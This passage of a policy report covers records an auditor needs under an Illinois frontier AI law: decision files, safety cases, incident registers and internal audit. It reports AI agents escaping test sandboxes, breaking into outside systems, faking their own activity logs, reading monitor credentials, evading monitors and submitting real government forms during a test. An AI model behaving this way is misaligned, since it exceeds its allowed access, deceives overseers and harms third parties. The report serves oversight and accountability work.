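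| Safeguards | A filter stopped 490 of 500 dangerous requests at its current settings (20 March). Account monitoring caught 90 of 100 staged attacks (24 March). |
| Remaining risk | Low for unskilled attackers; uncertain for a group that can get past the filter |
| Rejected options | Wait two weeks to repeat the test with five attempts per task; release to vetted customers only |
| Decision and conditions | Release on 31 March. Finish the repeated test by 14 April. Withdraw the model's network tools if it solves more than 60 percent. |
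| Dissent | The head of security wanted vetted customers only, because nobody had tested whether one trick defeats both safeguards. The chair's written answer follows. |
| Signature | The committee's chair, 30 March, 4:10 p.m., with the model and framework versions |

The threat scenario has to use the legal definition of harm as well as the company's own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A hospital attack that killed 200 people would fall short of that but exceed Illinois's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a statutory one. A committee that saw only the voluntary assessment could miss a risk the law covers.

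The entry on remaining risk is the hardest to write. In the example, the filter misses 2 percent of dangerous requests and monitoring misses 10 percent of attacks. If the two fail independently, an attempt gets past both 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2 percent of the time. If every attempt that gets past the filter also gets past monitoring, the figure is 2 percent, ten times as high. The head of security's dissent is about this difference, so omitting it from the file would hide the assumption on which the decision most depends.

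A record of the options the committee rejected shows that it had a real choice. Each release condition needs a date and an owner, because an auditor will ask for proof that somebody met it. If a developer makes its release conditional on repeating a test by 14 April and has no result by then, the developer has broken its own condition, whatever the test later shows.

### The argument for contemporaneous records

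Accountants record transactions as they happen rather than reconstructing them at the end of the year. Germer (2026) applies this principle to the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*. He considers the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification.

Records made at the time are even more important for decisions than for tests. An auditor can rerun a test if the checkpoint survives, but she cannot rerun a committee's judgment. By the time she arrives, staff know how the release turned out, and they will tend to remember having been confident if the year was quiet or having had doubts if there was a disaster, so only a record from before the release can show what they thought.

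For each piece of evidence, a record also needs the date the event happened and the date the company learned of it. According to a letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest of three cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A decision file from June could not have mentioned the April incident, and an auditor who had only the event date might wrongly accuse the committee of ignoring it.

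The same case shows the limit of Germer's argument, because a company that keeps good records still has to assign someone to read them. Anthropic could find the incident only because it had kept the transcripts, but nobody looked at them for three months.

### Safety cases and checklists

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The writer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each.

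Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains something close to one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its argument about misalignment claim by claim. Anthropic divides the danger into three sources: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each source i, it considers the probability p that the problem occurs, the expected harm h if it does, and the fraction u of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is

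risk = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ.

Anthropic supports its conclusions about these terms with numbered claims that express likelihood in words, such as that unknown, severe and broad misalignment is "very unlikely". The first is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without leaving signs in their reasoning or actions. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. It reasons that the claims would justify a "very low" rating but settles on "low" because of the uncertainty.

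Because the argument is laid out this way, a critic can identify which claims are wrong. Mowshowitz accepts several claims but rejects the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from broad misalignment that the company has missed. He argues that if the company has missed the misalignment, it has probably not guarded against it. He also doubts that ruling out eight specific routes to catastrophe, as Anthropic tries to do, rules out routes nobody thought of. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic treats the other two dangers in the report, automated research and chemical and biological weapons, less formally.

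A checklist is much easier to audit than a safety case. The auditor confirms that staff tested the filter, the committee met and the chair signed, and two auditors will usually agree on the answers. But if engineers later relax the filter's settings, the box marked "filter tested" stays ticked. In a safety case, the same change removes the evidence for the claim that the filter stops dangerous requests, and a reader can see which conclusions depended on that claim.

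A weakness of safety cases is that their writers set out to show that something is safe. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that its safety case had missed key dangers, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

An Illinois auditor needs both a checklist, to cover the steps the framework promises, and a safety case, to find out what the company was relying on when it made its decision. She can test whether the evidence exists, concerns the right version and reached the company in time. She should be wary of treating the quality of the argument as a criterion. Anthropic recommends that frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each danger threshold, but concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment.

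### How three companies document their decisions

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every release. Under its policy, company experts draft the report and collect internal criticism of its methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve the report. They send it, along with their decisions and the criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risk from other developers, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

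Passing on the internal criticism lets dissent reach senior leadership, which makes it one of the most useful parts of the procedure for an auditor. Each report must also list noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. The August report disclosed a serious departure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Any risk assessment from those eleven months that relied on the filters was wrong about those conversations.

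A periodic report cannot replace a decision file for each release. It describes risks as of a coverage date that can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's report published on 14 August had a coverage date of 15 July, the full 30 days earlier. Under its policy, Anthropic may include later information but does not commit to including all of it.

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI published some of its reasoning about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company found that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations. Before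 the release, OpenAI said it would at first restrict the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. By then the company had moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the new safeguards and the evidence against relying on them too much. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. But it was better at controlling its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

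These documents cover most of a decision file: the threat, evidence on both sides, safeguards, remaining risk, the decision and some conditions. An auditor would still want the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the options it turned down and any dissent.

Even the date of the first finding is slightly unclear. The announcement of 7 August dates it to "last night", but OpenAI wrote eleven days later that it had made the finding on 7 August. The difference is harmless to the public, but OpenAI required monitoring from the time of the finding whenever Astra used tools, so an auditor checking that requirement would need the exact time.

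In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it reviews a "safety case" before the external launch of a model that reaches one of its danger thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. An auditor can therefore ask for the safety case for each such release and the record of who found it adequate.

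### What outside reviewers disputed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments, and its reviews are the best available evidence of how well such documents withstand scrutiny by an outsider who sees the full text. In the first assessment, a pilot, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by METR and one by its own staff. Anthropic (2025) focused on evidence available up to 20 August, when it sent the main draft to reviewers, and asked both sets of reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate. METR's review of October 2025 drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal materials.

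The disagreements became sharper in 2026. In March, METR reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that the model might have recognized Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. It also pointed to minor misbehavior that the tests had not caught and thought there could be more. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

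According to METR's May 2026 review, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the survey was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field of research.

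In both 2026 reviews, METR supported the conclusion partly with evidence that Anthropic did not have when it released the model. An auditor has to judge separately whether the model was safe and whether the company had good grounds for releasing it. Evidence available by May may suggest that a model released in February was safe, even if the company lacked good grounds for releasing it at the time. Dated evidence in the decision file lets the auditor judge those grounds.

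Anthropic revised both documents in response to review. METR saw a new version of the sabotage report on 3 March. It expected the public text to match that version, and the section on automated research to change in similar ways. For each report, METR published reviews of the original and revised versions, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. Developers should also keep the original draft, because a file with only the corrected version would hide the miscounted answer.

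Outside review remains mostly optional. Anthropic's policy requires it only when a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusion. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review at other times. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

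### Models used inside the company

A company may use its most capable model for months without releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which it used "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

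Illinois would not require a system card for Model 2 unless Anthropic deployed it to others, but the framework must cover the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. According to Anthropic's own policy, such a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

#### The summaries due every three months

Developers must regularly send the Illinois agency summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, though a developer may set out another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries are due from 2027, a year before the framework and the audit. They are exempt from public records requests, and officials must restrict access to them. From 2028, the auditor can compare each summary with the full assessment.

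The Act does not specify how often a developer must make a new assessment, so a company that makes one a year could have nothing new to summarize in three of the four quarters. In those quarters, it would do better to send a short statement listing the models in internal use, confirming that the last assessment still holds, and naming the person who checked.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a useful format. In this pilot, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated the exact period covered, 16 February to 16 March, and said it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

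#### When to assess again

Internal use can expand without any event that looks like a release. Suppose that in January, 60 engineers ask a model for code suggestions and check each one. By April, 400 copies of the same model run overnight and edit training code, and nobody reads most of the changes. The January assessment no longer describes what the company is doing. The Act contains no trigger for a new one, so the developer has to write its own. A reassessment could be due when:

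- staff give the model a new kind of access, such as the internet or the training code;
- it works without human review for longer than the last assessment assumed;
- the number of users or copies passes a ceiling set in that assessment;
- a safeguard fails, or someone removes it;
- a new checkpoint is clearly more capable.

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analyzed in public. A company with this rule can put off the deadline by putting off the determination. Logging the date on which a model first met any of the conditions above, and allowing a week from then to make the determination, would prevent this delay.

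OpenAI now has a firmer control, requiring Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. It would not catch the engineers' problem in April, because the model had already been in use for months by then.

### Whether formal files hide doubt

People write differently when they expect an auditor to read it. A scientist who would tell a colleague "I'm not sure this test means anything" may write "results were within expected parameters" in a file. The law firm Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in litigation, which gives staff another reason for caution. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy welcomed the removal of old requirements that had been "distorting our safety efforts".

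The companies have been more candid in their formal documents than one would expect from this objection. Anthropic disclosed the eleven months without filters, and OpenAI published the finding that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much more than it had to. But this is weak evidence about decision files, since the companies chose what to publish and outsiders cannot see which doubts they left out.

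Making doubt a normal part of the file protects candor better than keeping no file, which would leave doubts in private conversations that the person who signs the release may never hear. Reviewers can write down their views, with a rough probability of serious harm, before they meet and learn what the chair thinks. The chair then answers each objection in writing. In its pilot, Anthropic went further and published a signed review by its own staff alongside the main report. Its later report on Claude Mythos Preview included a section on observations that could change the assessment.

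How the auditor responds to recorded doubts matters as much as the form used to record them. If she treats every doubt as a deviation, staff will stop recording them. She should count an answered objection as evidence that the control works. If a year of release files contains no disagreements, she should interview the reviewers before relying on the files.

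## Records of safety incidents

Risk assessments are sometimes wrong, and companies often find out through an incident. From 1 January 2027, a year before the first audits, every frontier developer must report the most serious incidents to Illinois within 72 hours. Incident files are therefore among the first records a company needs to have in order.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

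The Illinois General Assembly lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to draw it out does not count.

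Illinois sets an uneven threshold for reporting incidents. A company must report a loss of control that breaks one person's arm, but it need not report the theft of its best model's weights unless the theft leads to injury, death or a catastrophe.

California and New York use nearly the same definitions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, and differ mainly in their deadlines. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader. It includes a single death and serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. It also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt.

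| Deadline | Where | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Illinois, California | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (to the police or another suitable authority) |
| 72 hours | Illinois, New York | Any critical safety incident |
| 15 days | California | Any critical safety incident |
| 2 days | EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
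| 5 days | EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 days | EU Code | A death |
| 15 days | EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations |

For signatories to the EU Code, the deadline for an initial incident report runs from when they become aware of their model's involvement. They then send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

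California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A California Assembly analysis of the bill counted the 15 days from the incident itself. Under that reading, a report on an incident discovered months later would already be overdue.

### The incident file

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to schedule deliveries to its data center. At 09:00 on Monday, a monitor flags that the agent is sending commands to a contractor's automated forklifts, which nobody told it to operate. One of the forklifts has already broken a worker's arm, but the developer doesn't know that yet. The table shows the incident file at each stage from the alert to closure.

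| Step | What goes in the file | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monday 09:00: the alert, the model version and a link to the raw log | Nobody; the software adds the time |
| First log entry | 09:10: what the on-call engineer saw, and what she did not yet know | The engineer |
| Triage | 09:30: a severity score under criteria the company set beforehand; no known injury | The incident lead |
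| Containment | 09:40: the engineer saved the logs, stopped the agent and cut its network access | The incident lead |
| Legal classification | Tuesday 14:00: a loss of control that caused bodily injury; the facts behind that conclusion and any doubts | A named lawyer |
| Report | Wednesday 17:00: the exact text sent to each authority, with receipts | The safety officer |
| Cause analysis | Two weeks later: why the agent could reach the forklifts, and why the monitor raised an alert but did not block the commands | An engineer from another team |
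| Correction | Each fix, with an owner, a deadline and proof that it works | The owner of each fix |
| Closure | Six weeks later: test results for every fix; unresolved disagreements; changes to evaluations, safeguards and the framework | The chair of the safety committee |

Containment comes before the legal work because the forklifts will keep running in the meantime. Before shutting down an agent, the engineer saves the logs if she can do so in seconds, since the shutdown may destroy evidence of what the agent was doing. Nobody edits earlier entries. If the triage score turns out to be too low, the incident lead adds a new score with the time and the reason.

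*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, federal guidance published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, supports much of this. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI. They set out ten voluntary practices and advise developers to set severity criteria in advance, run drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. The outside channel matters in the forklift case because the contractor learns of the injury before the developer does.

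### When the 72 hours begin

In Illinois, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. At 09:00 on Monday, the company knows only that an agent did something odd. On Tuesday at 13:30, a support employee forwards an email from the contractor about the injury. By 14:00, engineers have matched the agent's commands to the forklift's movements, and the lawyer concludes that the incident is reportable. The report is due by 14:00 on Friday. The Act makes no exception for nights or weekends, so a developer that learns such facts on a Friday afternoon must report by Monday afternoon.

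If the log contained only the time of the alert, an auditor would put the deadline at Thursday 09:00 and might wrongly call a Friday morning report late. The log therefore has to record when the responsible person formed the belief, and on what evidence.

The file should show when each important fact first reached anyone at the company, as well as when someone put the facts together. Suppose the contractor's email reached the support inbox on Monday at 16:00 and stayed there overnight. An official could argue that the company had learned both essential facts by then, the stray commands and the injury, even though no single employee knew both. If so, the report was due on Thursday at 16:00. The statutory test depends on the facts a company has learned, so a company cannot gain time by postponing the meeting where its lawyer reaches a conclusion.

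The hypothetical company avoids the dispute by reporting on Wednesday. It can report this early because the required report is short, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a plain description. On the state's reporting form, the company will also indicate whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the company learns more later, it may file an amended report.

The 24-hour deadline is separate. If engineers discover at 15:00 on Tuesday that the agent left commands waiting in other forklifts, and that people are working near them, the company has until 15:00 on Wednesday to alert a suitable authority, but it should phone the contractor at once.

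### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company later gave unusually full dates for what its staff had noticed beforehand. In late May, an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet when they should not have been able to, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

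According to KQED, Hugging Face found and stopped the attack without outside help, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own tests until days later. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

An auditor would first ask who made the decision of 27 June, what severity score that person gave the alert, and whether they knew about the sighting in May. With a searchable register that had an entry for May, the on-call staff would have known that this was the second warning about the same kind of behavior. That might have changed their decision, and it would certainly have made the same decision harder to defend.

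Outside investigators did not settle these questions. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

The case also shows that the evidence in an incident file may be unreliable. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. For each log it relies on, a company should record whether the model could have altered the log, and look for a second source that the model could not have altered, such as the victim's own records.

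#### Whether California should have received a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about injury and damage, since nobody was hurt and no one has estimated the losses at close to $1 billion.

Deception is harder to assess. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED says it does. The faked activity logs look very much like deception aimed at monitoring, but lawmakers did not define the "materially increased" catastrophic risk that the logs would also have to show. A careful lawyer could decide either way and would need to record the reasons.

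Snow also spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood's findings came out only in late August. Any classification made by 10 August was therefore worth reviewing afterward. The same would apply in Illinois, where new facts could start a 72-hour reporting period for an event that a company had already recorded as not reportable.

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A file should keep both classifications with their dates, because the first one determines whether the incident goes to security engineers, who look for the network vulnerability, or to alignment researchers, who study why the model looked for one.

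OpenAI notified the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But Constantin points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal research model that did most of the work. The AI Act regulates models that a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released this one.

### Events judged not reportable

An auditor who sees only the incidents a company reported can check that each report was complete and on time, but she can't find incidents the company should have reported and didn't. For that, she needs a record of every event the company considered and decided not to report, with the facts it had and its reason. The reason should be one she can check part by part against the evidence, such as "No injury, no access to weights, and no sign that the agent hid its actions from us", rather than just "Not reportable".

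Suppose a developer's monitors raised 1,200 alerts in a year. Staff opened incident files for 40 of them and reported one. The auditor can read all 39 unreported files. She can also give a second lawyer the facts from ten of them, without the first lawyer's conclusions, and compare the two lawyers' answers. If they disagree about three, the developer's reporting criteria are too loose to rely on.

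To test whether the register is complete, the auditor starts from sources outside it, such as raw alerts, calls to on-call staff, employees' internal reports and emails from contractors, and checks that each serious event she finds has an entry. The company may withhold its lawyers' advice as privileged, but it can keep the facts and the final classification in a separate document that she can read.

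A register of safety incidents can easily be incomplete, as Anthropic's search of its evaluation transcripts in July 2026 shows. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all cyber evaluations on Thursday 23 July, the first day of the search, after finding signs that its models might have reached the internet. By Friday, among 141,006 evaluation runs, it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified its evaluation partner and the three organizations, although it had still not reached one of them when it published its account on 30 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

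The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that it had used an AI agent to search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. This was the oldest known incident. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and staff found it because an outside organization had asked for the records.

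None of the four appears to meet the Illinois definition, since Anthropic described no injuries and no attempts to deceive the company. But a 72-hour deadline would have been tight, falling on Sunday if counted from Thursday's first signs, or on Monday if counted from Friday's findings.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused an incident but didn't. NIST, NSA and CISA include any occurrence that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, their term for when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The agencies count such actions during training and evaluation, even if they affect nobody outside the company. If the forklifts had ignored the agent's commands, Illinois would not have required a report, but the federal agencies would probably still have called the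 event a control incident. If the agent had only gained access to the forklifts and sent no commands, it would have been a near miss.

The federal definition of a control incident also has a gap. It excludes cases where an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. A company that used only the federal categories could leave such attacks out of its register, even though Illinois might require it to report one that hurt someone.

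If Anthropic had recorded a model's first real visa applications in May and fixed the cause, it could have prevented more in August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form during testing. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete applications across the two months. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

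GovAI wants lawmakers to require reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious near misses. Critics can reasonably object that trivial reports would overwhelm officials. California's emergency office made a similar point when it told Mission Local that the state's law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. Companies may also stop looking for near misses if each one they find brings an investigation.

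To address the second problem, GovAI suggests trying safe harbor arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. A company can solve the problem of volume more easily than a state agency can, because it can log every near miss in two lines and write a full analysis only for those above a set severity.

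### From an incident to a change

An incident file that ends with "engineers fixed the configuration" has probably closed too early. For every incident and serious near miss, the company should ask three questions and record the answers, even when the answer is that nothing needs to change:

- Should an evaluation have revealed this behavior, and does an existing result now need correcting?
- Which safeguard failed or was missing, and who has tested the replacement?
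- Does the framework, or a risk assessment that relied on the failed safeguard, need revision?

The first fix after an incident may not be enough. Sabin reports that OpenAI's investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools did not work. Closing the hole in the network would not have changed that behavior, and later models might have found another hole. OpenAI also had to correct the training process, and it would need a new evaluation to show that the correction had worked.

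Anthropic wrote that it could have prevented its three incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every path to the internet before testing began, monitoring the logs as the tests ran, and telling the models which systems were off limits. It promised to monitor transcripts more widely and check vendors more rigorously, and a month later it published a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An auditor can test each promise. For vendor checks, she would ask for the list of outside test environments, the date someone last verified each one, and proof that the company uses none that failed.

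Federal officials advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. The incident file should therefore contain a signed decision to restart and the evidence for it. Without one, staff can restart a paused evaluation simply because someone needs the results.

### What governments have published

There is little official information on how many incidents developers have reported. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that California's emergency office must write a yearly report with anonymized totals. The first is not due until 2027, and Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029. Both states exempt individual reports from public records requests. At the hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

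A total of zero reported incidents could mean that no incident met the definition or that companies classified the difficult ones as not reportable.

The federal government has also begun to ask for incident reports. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems, the White House told AI developers in October that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that a White House task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the process. Until he defines "incident" and "immediately", a developer can at least record when it told federal officials about each event, whom it told, and what it said, so that its state and federal reports agree.

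## Governance and internal checks

Good records are of little use if nobody in the company has the power to act on them. The Illinois auditor's report must assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's wording, these people are responsible for the work of contractors as well as employees. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters affected 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web. An officer who oversees only employees' work could easily miss a gap like that.

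### Signs of real authority

A letter of appointment can prove that a company has designated a safety officer, but proving that the officer is empowered is harder. Latham & Watkins suggest appointing a chief AI safety officer, giving a board committee oversight of catastrophic risk, writing down how staff escalate incidents, and reviewing compliance regularly. A company could do all of this and still ignore its safety officer, so an auditor needs evidence of how much power the officer has in practice.

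| Sign of power | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to delay a release | The release system needs her approval; a written rule names who can overrule her | The chief executive can overrule her without leaving a record |
| Budget and staff | Her requests for people and computing power, with the answers | She borrows testers from the team whose model she is judging |
| Access to the board | Minutes of her meetings with directors, without the chief executive present | Managers edit her reports before directors see them |
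| Job security | Only the board can dismiss her or set her pay | Her bonus depends on launch dates |
| Record of use | Releases she delayed, conditions she set, requests she refused | She approved long reports within minutes |

The best evidence of whether an internal check works is the record of its use, but that record can be ambiguous. Suppose an officer approved all 12 releases in a year. She may approve releases without scrutiny, or engineers may fix problems before they ask her because they know she would refuse. If the files show that engineers changed their plans after her comments in five of the 12 cases, she has influence even though she never blocked a release.

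### The three-lines model

One officer cannot check a whole company's work. Many large companies divide the job using the three-lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI applied it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), partly because it is often unclear who in such a company is responsible for risk. At a frontier developer, the lines would be:

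1. The engineers who build, test and release models. They own the risks and do the safety work.
2. A risk and compliance team, which helps the engineers, checks their work and challenges it.
3. Internal audit, which examines whether the engineers' work and the risk team's checks are effective. It reports to the board of directors, so managers cannot filter its findings.

Suppose engineers relax a filter's settings. They should then test it again on dangerous requests. The risk team compares the new settings with the last tested ones and blocks the change if nobody has run the test. Later in the year, an internal auditor picks ten filter changes and finds that the risk team checked only six. She tells the board, which would otherwise have known only that the company had a procedure for checking changes. The board can then ask why the team missed the other four.

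### The case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) starts from the weak position of directors, most of whom work part-time and depend on executives for information. Executives may tell directors what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports the size of the risks to the board, and the head of internal audit advises the board on how far to trust that report. Internal auditors can also challenge engineers who play down a worrying test result because they want to release a model.

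Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Some directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett admits it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

He also cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That evidence is suggestive at best, because well-run companies may simply be more willing to pay for good internal auditors. No comparable evidence existed for AI developers, since none seemed to have an internal audit function when he wrote.

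Companies now have more reason to create an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose who does the assessment. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but the function does not have to cover AI safety.

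#### Cost

Schuett accepts that internal audit could delay a release by weeks or months if it found flaws in a risk assessment and the board ordered a new one. He replies that rushed releases are costly too, citing Alphabet's $100 billion loss in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak because internal auditors who examine risk procedures would probably not have caught a factual error in a demonstration. A better reply is that internal audit can make the outside audit cheaper. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, an outside auditor may use the work of internal auditors who are competent and objective.

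The cost also depends on what internal auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues find that checking models directly is the most expensive, and that the findings go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Checks of access controls, monitoring and incident response cost less, and their findings stay valid for longer. Reviews of who makes decisions are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid the longest.

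An annual plan may still be too slow. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely involved in attacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A developer that fixed its audit plan in January could have spent the autumn examining the wrong risks. Gomez and colleagues suggest reserving some capacity for unscheduled reviews, which can give limited assurance in six to eight weeks.

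#### Missing expertise

Few people know both AI and internal auditing. Schuett advises developers to train some professional auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues favor employing a head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The company's own auditors can then handle the most sensitive material. Engineers who become internal auditors should wait before they examine controls they helped to design.

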